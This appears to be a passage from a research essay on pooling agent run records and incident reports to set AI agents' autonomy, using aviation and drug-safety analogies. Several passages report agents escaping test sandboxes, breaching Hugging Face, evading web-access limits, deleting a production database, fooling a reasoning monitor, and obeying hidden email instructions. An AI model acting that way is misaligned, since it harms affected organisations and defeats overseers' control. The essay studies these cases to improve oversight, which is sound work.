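VentureBeat's two surveys are easier to compare. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of organizations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems based on automated test results alone, or were working towards it. In August the figure was 56%, and the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%. VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups, with 140 people in August, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of the fall. Among organizations that test agents and other AI features before release, 61% had seen one pass and then fail customers within the past year.

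Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. In Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer individual actions than new users but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see any review that customers did later in their own systems.

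Two later reports cover Claude Code alone. In about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per prompt. By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so reviewers might be more attentive if a company asks them about whole plans. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

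Users seem to grant an agent autonomy as they get used to it, or when they are busy, rather than when its measured failure rate falls below a threshold. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes this kind of fatigue. It notes that several sources now favour graduated autonomy, in which operators match the type of oversight to a task's length and stakes.

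### Raising autonomy in stages

Aviation has used staged authority since 1985 for two-engine airliners on long routes. If one engine fails, the airplane must reach an airport on the remaining engine, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how many minutes away the nearest suitable airport may be. FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008) describes the original approach, which required the world's airlines together to have 250,000 hours of experience with a combination of airplane and engine. An airline then needed 12 months of its own experience with that combination before flying up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that level before flying up to 180 minutes away.

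The required reliability also rises with each stage. Under FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the world fleet may have at most 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for approval up to 120 minutes, 0.02 up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. An airline with ten such airplanes, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would expect 1.6 shutdowns a year at a rate of 0.02 and four at 0.05. A year of its own data would not be enough to tell these rates apart reliably, so it needs the fleet's record. Even after the airplane is approved, FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121* requires each airline to show that it can maintain the required reliability itself before it may fly the routes.

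A travel company could follow a similar procedure, using outside evidence to set the starting level of autonomy and the length of the first trial. After that, it would need local evidence for each increase, even if every other member of the pool had already granted more autonomy.

| What the agent does alone | What D needs first | What would reduce autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, because an employee approves every change | Pool evidence that the agent is worth trying | |
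| Changes that customers can easily reverse | 95th percentile below 3.3% after a local trial | Nine failures in 200 audited runs, or a new agent version |
| All changes up to $500 | The same test for the costlier changes, with a lower threshold | The same triggers, or any serious failure |

A already passes the test for the middle level and can start there. B should stay at the first level. D also starts there, and the 95th percentile of its failure rate falls below 3.3% after 32 clean runs. Without the pool, it would need 89. Those 32 runs cost D about $26 in expected savings, so the choice between the average and the 95th percentile hardly matters, and D might as well run the trial. Based on the pool's curve, D has about a 55% chance of completing it without a failure. With one failure, D would need 74 runs in total.

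The trial is useful only if the employee really checks the changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes five tiers of autonomy, from agents that can only read or suggest to agents that act without approval at the time. A deployer that claims to approve every important action has to provide approval logs showing that reviewers take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If reviewers approve everything reflexively, the deployment belongs in a higher autonomy tier, whatever its settings.

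For the third level, suppose a failure costs $200, which lowers the threshold to 1%. If the pool's curve also applies to these changes, only about 14% of companies have failure rates that low. D should therefore expect to keep reviewing these changes, no matter how well its first trial goes.

A fixed wait of several months would suit agents badly, because a developer may replace the model before it ends. The FAA relaxed its requirement, and most later approvals used an accelerated route that didn't require experience with the specific combination of airplane and engine. The FAA let some airlines use experience with a related engine instead, or simulations and demonstrations. D could similarly shorten its trial by replaying past requests in a test environment, if those requests resemble its current work.

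The triggers for reducing autonomy need to allow for chance. If D's true failure rate is 2%, about 2% of 200-run batches will have nine or more failures. If the rate rises to 6%, a trigger of nine failures will detect the change in a single batch about 85% of the time. A trigger of seven would detect it 96% of the time, but would also give a false alarm in 11% of batches if the rate were still 2%. Over 12 batches, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 75% with a trigger of seven and 22% with a trigger of nine.

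Under FAA's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*, an airline whose shutdown rate over 12 months exceeds 0.03 per 1,000 engine-hours at the 180-minute level must look for common causes and report within 30 days. That trigger is looser than the fleet limit of 0.02, which makes sense because one airline's record is noisier than the fleet's. An agent's deployer can act faster than an airline because it can restore review immediately, at $2 per run, and investigate afterwards. Claude Code automatically returns to manual approval if its check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress.

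### Should bad news count for more than good news?

Suppose B's agent cancels a customer's return flight because of an instruction hidden in an email. If D's agent reads emails with the same tools, D has learned that this can happen, even if its customers are different. D would have learned much less from a clean record at B, because B might handle easy trips or fail to notice mistakes.

Suppose, for example, that D initially sees a 50% chance that the agent has a flaw that makes it fail on one in every thousand trips with several stops. One confirmed failure from this flaw raises that probability to 100%. Another company's 500 clean runs on simple trips leave it at 50%, and 500 clean runs on trips with several stops lower it only to 38%.

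Aviation rules also treat good and bad news unequally. A manufacturer seeking FAA approval must consider relevant problems with similar equipment on other types of airplane, as far as it can reasonably get the information. It may count successful experience on another airplane towards the 250,000 hours, but a significant portion of those hours must come from the airplane it wants approved.

The argument against giving failures extra weight is that a failure proves something can happen but not how often it does. A pool of 100 companies with 1,000 runs each per month and a 2% failure rate would record 2,000 failures a month. If D restored full review after each one, its agent would never run unsupervised. Extra weight also inflates the estimated failure rate. If the pool operator counted outside failures in full and outside successes at half, a true rate of 2% would look like 3.9%. D would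 then pay $2 per run to prevent $1.20 of losses. The additional prompts could also make its reviewers less careful, as happened to Anthropic's testers in long sessions.

The FAA also limits how far airlines and manufacturers must react. For approval up to 180 minutes, a manufacturer doesn't have to fix the cause of every engine shutdown if the fleet's rate is at or below 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

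I think the asymmetry is right for deciding what to test, but not for estimating the failure rate. After the incident at B, D should check whether its agent has the same tools and permissions as B's, and send it a similar email in a test environment. If the failure recurs, D can block cancellations that start from emails and let the agent continue its other work. If the failure is severe or irreversible, D should block the action before testing. When estimating the failure rate, the operator should still count the incident as one failure among all the pool's runs.

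### When every company fails at once

Partial pooling treats companies' failures as independent, given their failure rates, but a bad update or a successful attack can simultaneously affect every company that shares a model.

Suppose each of 100 companies has a 1% chance per month of a breakdown in which its agent ruins most of its bookings. If breakdowns are independent, about one company will have one each month, and the chance of ten or more in the same month is about one in 13 million. If every breakdown comes from the shared model, each company's risk is still 1% a month and the average is still one breakdown a month, but about once in eight years all 100 companies fail together. D's expected loss from its own bookings is the same in both cases. But when all 100 fail together, airline call centres would be overloaded, D would have to compete with the other companies for temporary staff,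 and an insurer that covered all of them could go bankrupt.

A clean record gives much less reassurance about shared failures than about independent ones. After ten months without a breakdown, the pool has 1,000 company-months of experience. If the companies were independent, the 95% upper limit on the breakdown rate would be about 0.3% per company per month. But the shared model has been observed for only ten months, so the limit for a failure that would hit every company is about 26% a month, and adding more companies wouldn't lower it.

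Attacks make this worse because attackers repeat whatever works. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm working for Anthropic, tried 72 attacks with hidden instructions, ten times each. None worked on three Claude models using the automated check, while 5.83% of attempts worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automated review. A company using the second system can't infer that about 6% of future attacks will succeed, because someone who finds a working attack can use it on every company with the same setup.

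*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* identifies a similar risk inside large banks, where staff build many agents on one platform. A compromised tool or overly broad permissions would affect every agent at once without appearing in any single agent's assessment. The paper proposes assessing the platform separately and voiding the assessments of all its agents if the platform breaks its stated limits.

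Members of a pool could also stagger their updates. The FAA has a similar rule for airlines, which generally forbids them from working on two similar critical systems during the same maintenance visit if a mistake could cause one of them to fail. When an airline can't avoid this, different technicians must do the work, or a second qualified person must supervise. If ten companies in a pool updated a day before the rest, they would complete about 330 runs in that time. A fault that raised the failure rate from 2% to 20% would cause about 66 failures in those runs instead of seven, early enough to warn the other 90 companies.

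Staggered updates won't stop an attack, so each company also needs to limit how much its agent can do before someone notices a problem. If D's agent makes 50 changes an hour and all of them fail for four hours, D loses $12,000. An estimate based on its usual 2% failure rate would be only $240. A lower hourly limit would reduce the worst-case loss proportionally. D should also keep enough trained staff to take over from the agent.

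### Severe harms that are too rare to measure

Some failures are so costly that even a very small probability changes the decision. Suppose D's agent could cancel every customer's booking at a cost of $5 million. A one-in-a-million chance of this per run adds $5 to the expected cost, far more than the 80 cents D gains by dropping review. A $2 review that always caught this failure would be worthwhile for that reason alone, unless the probability were below one in 2.5 million.

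No feasible pool could show that an agent fails catastrophically in fewer than one in 2.5 million runs. By the rule of three, that would require 7.5 million runs without such a failure, which would take more than six years at 100,000 runs a month. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, which is especially doubtful for a catastrophe that a single bad update could cause. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the FAA's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing from flight records alone that the target had been met would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic error.

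Aviation relies on design as well as flight records. For example, the FAA requires airplanes on these long routes to have at least three independent sources of electrical power. D can likewise make the catastrophe impossible, or at least much smaller, by removing the agent's permission to cancel bookings in bulk. Software outside the agent could also limit it to ten cancellations an hour. Then even if nobody noticed a problem for four hours, the agent could cancel only 40 bookings, at a cost of $2,400.

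*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* ranks 12 types of action, largely by how reversible they are, from reading data to moving money and creating other agents. Judged by actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads data is less risky than one that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval. The proposal also sets minimum safety requirements that an agent must meet separately, so good average results can't hide a critical failure.

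D can test a limit much more efficiently than it can measure a one-in-a-million failure. It can ask the agent to cancel 11 bookings, send requests through two accounts at once, or hide an instruction in an email. If any attempt succeeds, the limit doesn't work. If they all fail, that is weaker evidence that the limit does work, because someone else may think of a better attempt. Anthropic's automated check is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The pool can help without estimating a failure rate, since any member that finds a way around a limit can warn the others.

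## Using incident reports when the number of runs is unknown

Company D may hear that another company's agent cancelled a customer's flight because of a malicious email, without learning how many emails that agent had handled safely. Most of what companies shared about agents in 2026 was like this. Drug regulators have used similar reports for decades to decide what to investigate, and sometimes to suspend a product before anyone has measured the risk.

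### Reports about medicines and vaccines

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after approval. Regulators need it because trials are too small to find rare side effects. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, and a million people may take the drug once it is on sale.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports through its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Patients, doctors and pharmacists report voluntarily, while drug companies must forward the reports they receive. A usable report identifies a patient, a suspected drug, a reaction and a reporter. Many reports also give the dose, the dates, the patient's other medicines and the outcome. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run a similar system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting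 System (VAERS), to which anyone can submit a report. Reporters don't have to prove that the product caused the problem in either system.

Suppose FAERS receives 500 reports of liver failure after a new drug. To calculate a rate, the FDA would need to know how many people took the drug and how many of them had liver failure, whether or not anyone reported it. It would also have to remove cases in which something else damaged the liver, as well as duplicates, since a doctor and a drug company may both report the same patient. For vaccines, the FDA knows roughly how many doses people received, but the other problems remain.

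Reports about agents have the same gaps. They also tend to leave out what an investigator would need to find an incident's cause because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, they rely mostly on public information.

### How many failures go unreported

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of side effects never reached a reporting system. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

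Later work on vaccines found even more variation. Miller and colleagues (2020) compared VAERS with rates from medical records. They estimated that VAERS had received 13% to 76% of anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) cases, depending on the vaccine. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, the range was 12% to 64%. An analyst therefore can't correct for missing reports by multiplying every count by the same number.

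Underreporting matters even if someone knows the number of runs. Suppose companies have reported 30 wrong refunds by the retailer's agent, and the developer discloses that the agent handled 100,000 refunds at those companies. The reported rate is 0.03%, below the retailer's limit of 0.1%. If companies reported wrong refunds as often as doctors report side effects, the true number would be about 500 based on the median study, and between 167 and 1,500 based on the middle half of the studies. The failure rate would then be between 0.17% and 1.5%, which is above the limit. Nobody has measured what share of agents' failures companies report, so the range for agents could be quite different.

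Doctors often fail to report adverse drug reactions because they think only serious ones matter, or because they keep putting it off, according to a 2023 review by García-Abeijon and colleagues. People who find flaws in AI systems have additional problems. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes how even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report. Developers may have several inboxes for different kinds of flaw, and a report sent to one developer doesn't reach the others.

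Companies can also see a problem without treating it as an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Reports of these near misses could have warned other companies. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case, which OpenAI did not disclose for weeks.

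### Publicity brings in more reports

In 2007, the maker of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' inactive ingredients. The medicine had drawn 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years. It drew more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, a roughly 2,000-fold rise in the monthly rate. Tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets. *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) attributes much of the rise to news coverage, which led patients to connect ordinary symptoms with the tablets. Some patients may still have reacted to the change, but the number of reports can't be used to estimate how many.

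Publicity affects AI incident databases more directly because they rely largely on the news. In the AI Incident Database, an incident is one event and a report is one account of it. By October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando et al., 2025) explains that human editors decide which reports describe the same event. The accounts can be hard to match. When a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, one headline gave the number of workers treated (54) and another gave the number sent to hospital (24). Counting reports instead of incidents would mostly measure press coverage. Two incidents in the database involving Anthropic's models have 16 reports each, while an incident said to involve at least 10,000 harmful chatbots has one.

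Counting incidents instead of reports doesn't solve the problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the database's self-driving car incidents with collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which requires companies testing such cars to report every collision. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database recorded no more than four incidents a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

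Abraham and colleagues then classified each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents to a persistent problem. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Part of the mismatch is probably because the database also includes accidents with supervised Teslas. But an analyst who used the database alone would have missed two changes in the collision series, in April 2020 and December 2021, that were probably related to the pandemic and its effect on testing.

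Reading the incident reports was more informative than counting them. Abraham and colleagues used the reports to work out when one company's cars first appeared in California and when a competitor launched and stopped. These events changed how many miles the cars drove, so they explain changes in the number of incidents, but they don't show whether the cars became safer per mile.

### Comparing shares of reports

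Disproportionality analysis can extract some information from incident reports even when the number of runs is unknown. The analyst asks whether wrong payments, for example, make up an unusually large share of the reports about an agent, rather than how often the agent makes them.

| | Reports of wrong payments | All reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent X | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| Other agents | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |

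The proportional reporting ratio is one share divided by the other:

(30/300) / (50/5,000) = 10

Some kinds of under-reporting cancel out. If agent X's users are three times as likely as other agents' users to report any given failure, the 30 and the 300 are both three times as large as they would otherwise be, and the share is still 10%. British drug regulators have looked more closely at a drug and a reaction when the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three reports, and the result passed a statistical test.

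The ratio is misleading when reporting changes for only one type of failure, or when other types of failure become less common. Suppose a news story about agent X doubles its reports of wrong payments from 30 to 60. Its total rises from 300 to 330, and the ratio rises from 10 to about 18 per 100 reports. Suppose instead that the developer improves the agent by fixing half of its other faults. Reports of other failures fall from 270 to 135, so wrong payments are 30 of 165 reports, and the ratio is again about 18. It would also be about 18 if wrong payments had really doubled, so the analyst can't tell from the ratio alone which of these happened.

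An agent that is bad at everything can also look normal. If agent Y makes every type of error ten times as often as other agents, wrong payments will still be about 1% of its reports, so its ratio will be about 1. If agent X mainly issues refunds while the other agents mainly write code, most of the difference may come from the type of work. Analysts should compare agents that do similar jobs and have similar permissions, which they can do only if the reports record both.

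### Shrinking ratios that rest on a few reports

Suppose agent Z has only two reports, and one concerns a wrong payment. Its ratio is (1/2)/(1/100), or 50, five times as high as agent X's. A list sorted by ratio would put Z above X based on one report.

In 1999, the statistician William DuMouchel proposed a remedy for the FDA's drug reports. The analyst first calculates how many reports to expect. If 1% of other agents' reports concern wrong payments, the analyst expects 0.02 such reports among agent Z's two and 3 among agent X's 300. The number received follows a Poisson distribution whose average is the expected number multiplied by the agent's true ratio. This is the gamma-Poisson model used earlier for failures per hour, with the expected number of reports in place of hours.

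In a simple version, the prior for the true ratio is Gamma(1, 1), which has an average of 1. With *N* reports received and *E* expected, the posterior is Gamma(1 + *N*, 1 + *E*), so

shrunken ratio = (1 + *N*) / (1 + *E*)

| Agent | Reports received | Reports expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio | 5th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z | 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 1.96 | 0.35 |
| X | 30 | 3 | 10 | 7.75 | 5.6 |

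The prior has the same effect as adding one report to both the observed and expected counts. One report is 50 times agent Z's expected count, so Z's ratio falls from 50 to about 2. It is a third of agent X's expected count, so X's ratio falls only from 10 to 7.75. DuMouchel's full method uses a mixture of two Gamma curves and estimates their shapes from the whole database instead of choosing them in advance. Drug safety analysts often investigate when the 5th percentile of the ratio is above 2, a threshold that agent X easily passes but agent Z does not.

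AI incident databases are still too small for this method to find much. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, ranging from identity fraud to rent-setting. If one agent accounted for 5% of them and wrong payments for 2%, the expected number of wrong payments by that agent would be 0.15. Three such incidents would have a shrunken ratio of about 3.5, but a 5th percentile of only 1.2. A shared system for ordinary failures could collect enough reports, provided companies used the same categories.

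Shrinkage reduces false alarms caused by chance, but it can't correct for publicity, so the 60 reports after the news story would still produce a high ratio. Shrinkage also gives a single report little weight, however severe the failure, so someone needs to read reports of severe failures individually.

### One signal that held up and one that mostly did not

In August 1998, the FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 infants given a placebo had intussusception, a difference that could easily have been chance. In intussusception, part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. By early July 1999, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination, mostly within a week of a dose.

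That number was not obviously high. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and their normal rate of intussusception was around 51 cases per 100,000 a year, so about 15 cases should have occurred by coincidence in the week after a dose. But VAERS receives only some of the cases that occur, so 15 reports probably meant that there were many more. The CDC recommended suspending vaccinations that month and began a study comparing infants who'd had intussusception with infants who had not. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. The study found that the risk was about 22 times as high in the 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The vaccine caused roughly one case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated.

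The FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in October 2010 for preventing strokes. The usual alternative was warfarin, which doctors had used since the 1950s. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, counted 542 deaths in the reports about dabigatran for 2011 and 72 in those about warfarin, although far more people took warfarin. The FDA then checked the records of insurers and health systems through a pilot of Sentinel, its network for querying such databases. In those records, new users of warfarin had serious bleeding about twice as often as new users of dabigatran.

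Doctors probably reported bleeding more readily with dabigatran because it was new, whereas they already knew that warfarin caused bleeding. The reports were still partly right, since a larger FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients in 2014 found more stomach and bowel bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, but less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths. A company that switches to a new agent should expect a similar bias in its incident reports, because staff will report the new agent's mistakes but not bother to report familiar ones.

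The FDA and CDC could answer both questions because they had access to data with denominators. For agents, the equivalent would be pooled data that includes run counts, or a test in which a deployer tries to reproduce the failure.

### What AI incident collections contain

Existing collections differ in what they count as an incident.

| Collection | What it includes | Size or example |
| --- | --- | --- |
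| AI Incident Database | Harms and near-harms of many kinds, mostly from news coverage | 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Public incidents and hazards, with AI-generated summaries | An agent that deleted a company's database |
| METR catalogue | Agents that acted clearly against a user's intention | 44 incidents |
| Anthropic's September review | Unauthorized access to outside systems, found by searching its own records | 4 incidents, involving 7 runs |

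METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it hid. Of its 44 incidents, 25 involved both to some degree. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, leaves out honest mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misunderstood a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a rental software company. On that description, the incident wouldn't qualify for METR's list, but the retailer has at least as much reason to worry about mistakes as about disobedience. Because such collections include different kinds of incidents, adding up or comparing their totals would be misleading.

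Anthropic's disclosures are unusual because they include the number of runs examined. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and found three incidents (Fortune, 2026). One incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same target, so six runs failed in total. The rate was therefore about one incident per 47,000 runs, or one failed run in about 23,500.

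The search had also missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, and then a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts came from work in which the agent could never have reached an outside system, so they shouldn't count as exposure for this type of failure.

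Company D shouldn't use any of these figures for its own agent. All four incidents happened in exercises that instructed the model to break into a system. The usual safeguards were off, and a configuration error had left the internet connected. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed from outside evaluations also involved reduced safeguards, and in the tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the evaluators had deliberately switched on internet access.

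The details are more useful to D. The check built into Claude Code, which caught most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test with human reviewers, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another monitor, which reads the agent's reasoning after the fact, would have missed one because, like the agent, it treated the agent's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true. D can ask whether its own automated check relies on the agent's explanations. Anthropic has published the transcript of that incident, so other companies can run their own monitors on it.

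Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed in October with less severe cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Anthropic understandably withheld the affected organizations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the omissions make it harder for a deployer to judge whether its own agent could do the same.

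As with deployers' failure counts, the developer with the fewest disclosed incidents may be the one that looked least.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Companies could report such incidents through the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Its sponsor, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is a group of more than 120 organizations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. According to Axios, members would have to report an incident if an AI system

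- gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorization,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to.

Members would also report certain near misses. They'd have to report an incident even if the agent seemed to believe it was in a simulation, which would cover the cases Anthropic found.

| Deadline | What the member must do |
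| --- | --- |
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on the remedy |

Cybersecurity Dive's account of the draft reports the 72-hour rule and notes that security, legal and investigative constraints could limit the 30-day report. Members would preserve the agent's logs and the identities and credentials it used. An investigator could use these to work out, for example, whether the agent broke through a restriction or had a password it should never have received.

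Companies should treat the four-day report as provisional. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. Nearly six weeks later, after more thorough tests, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that the targets were real. A deployer that read just the first account might have fixed only its network settings.

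SAFE would probably be most useful for the tests it might publish. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could release reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations based on the incidents. D could then test its own agent for a failure that occurred at another company without seeing that company's confidential records.

SAFE gives no legal protection to companies that report. Its organizers modelled it on NASA's aviation reporting system, but pilots who report to NASA can avoid some penalties for unintentional violations. A SAFE member that reports its mistakes could be disclosing them to future opponents in court. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends trying out legal protections for early, candid reports. It also recommends extending reporting rules to near misses, since California officials said even the Hugging Face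 breach fell below the state's threshold. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that companies want to share and that there has been little pushback.

SAFE is still a proposal, listed as a current request for comments on the Open Secure AI Alliance's homepage, *AI security has to be built in the open*. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were involved in the incidents that prompted it, were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. SAFE also wouldn't cover most of the failures that concern the retailer. An agent that refunds $80 instead of $60 hasn't broken into anything or exposed any secrets, so its owner would have nothing to report under SAFE.

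### Which autonomy decisions reports can inform

Incident reports are most useful for deciding whether to suspend a permission. After reading about an agent that deleted a database, a company can check whether its own agent's credentials allow it to delete both live data and backups. If they do, the company can suspend that permission the same day. It doesn't need to know whether agents delete databases once in a thousand runs or once in a million, because its agent probably never needs to delete backups.

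When the permission is useful, the company has to weigh the cost of suspending it. Suppose D's agent changes payment details 200 times a week, and reviewing each change would cost $2, or $400 a week. If a hijacked change would cost D $50,000 and reviewers would catch it, a week of review is worthwhile when the chance of one that week is above 0.8%. The report doesn't include that probability. But if D's agent has the same tools as the one in the report and D hasn't yet tested the attack, the chance could easily be above 0.8%.

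D should set a date for reconsidering the suspension, since temporary precautions can easily become permanent. After RotaShield's withdrawal, American infants had no rotavirus vaccine until 2006. D could restore the permission once its safeguards have stopped the reported attack in a test.

Disproportionality can help a company choose what to audit. If wrong payments have a shrunken ratio of 7.75 for the retailer's agent, the retailer should check more refunds and perhaps fewer answers about opening hours. The ratio does not mean that the agent makes 7.75 times as many wrong payments as other agents.

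If another source gives a reliable count of runs, incident reports can also show that an agent fails too often. Suppose other shops have confirmed 200 separate wrong refunds among the 100,000 that the agent handled for them. Unreported errors could only add to that number, so the failure rate at those shops was at least 0.2%, twice the retailer's limit. The retailer should keep having its employee approve the agent's refunds unless it has good evidence that its own refunds are easier.

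However, thirty reports, or even none, would not show that the error rate was below 0.1%, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported. Incident reports therefore can't justify removing human approval, raising a spending limit or skipping a local trial. For those decisions, the retailer needs records that include successful runs.

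## Choosing who runs the pool and why companies would contribute

Only other deployers can supply the records the retailer needs. A deployer that supplies them pays to record and audit its runs, and it risks embarrassment and lawsuits if its failures become known. Most of the benefit, however, goes to other companies.

Suppose 100 travel companies could join a pool. Contributing costs each company $2,000 a year, and each company's records save every member $50 a year in unnecessary reviews and avoidable failures. If all of them contribute, each gains 100 × $50 − $2,000 = $3,000 a year. But a company that withholds its records and still reads the results, which economists call free riding, gains 99 × $50 = $4,950. Whatever the others do, withholding saves a company $2,000 and costs it $50, so if every company reasons this way, the pool will be empty.

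A deployer can also wait for others to test the agent. If D handles 1,000 changes a month and expects to save 80 cents on each by dropping review, a six-month wait costs it $4,800. If the first companies to drop review have a 1% chance of discovering a fault that costs them $1 million, going first costs $10,000 on average, so D would rather wait.

Real companies gain different amounts from the pool. If the retailer pays $2 to approve each of its 600 refunds a year, the pool can save it at most $1,200 a year in approvals. The pool therefore has to make contributing cheap for small companies. Large companies have plenty of runs of their own, so the pool also has to offer them something besides a failure rate, such as early warning of rare faults.

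### What companies disclose now

Companies disclose little about AI failures in their reports to investors, even when the failures are already public. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the US and searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed over the following 12 months. The filings identified only four of the incidents. For three more, they mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident.

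General warnings about AI were much more common, accompanying 278 incidents, but only 84 of them matched both the technology and the kind of harm. The few specific disclosures mostly involved large losses or formal legal action. For example, Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary.

Companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so the low count doesn't mean that they broke the law. Chincholikar and Chawla also didn't search press releases or company websites. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the incidents, but the result doesn't depend on them alone. Without the five companies that had the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining 53 still had no specific disclosure of the incident or its legal consequences.

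*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after each one. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to independent news media. Companies seem more willing to discuss risks that could cost them money. That is mildly encouraging for a pool of refund errors, since shops bear much of the cost, but a general warning in a filing doesn't record individual runs or failures.

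### How working exchanges get their data

The offshore oil industry's OREDA database is probably the closest model for a pool of agent records, because competing companies contribute both failure records and operating histories. According to OREDA, Norway's petroleum regulator started it in 1981, and a group of oil companies took over in 1983. By 2020 it had 43,000 failure records from more than 18,000 pieces of equipment (Offshore, 2020).

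OREDA's members must supply data of a minimum quality and volume and pay an annual fee. A company that joins late must also give something in return for the earlier records, usually both data and money. OREDA says non-members can buy access to part of the database.

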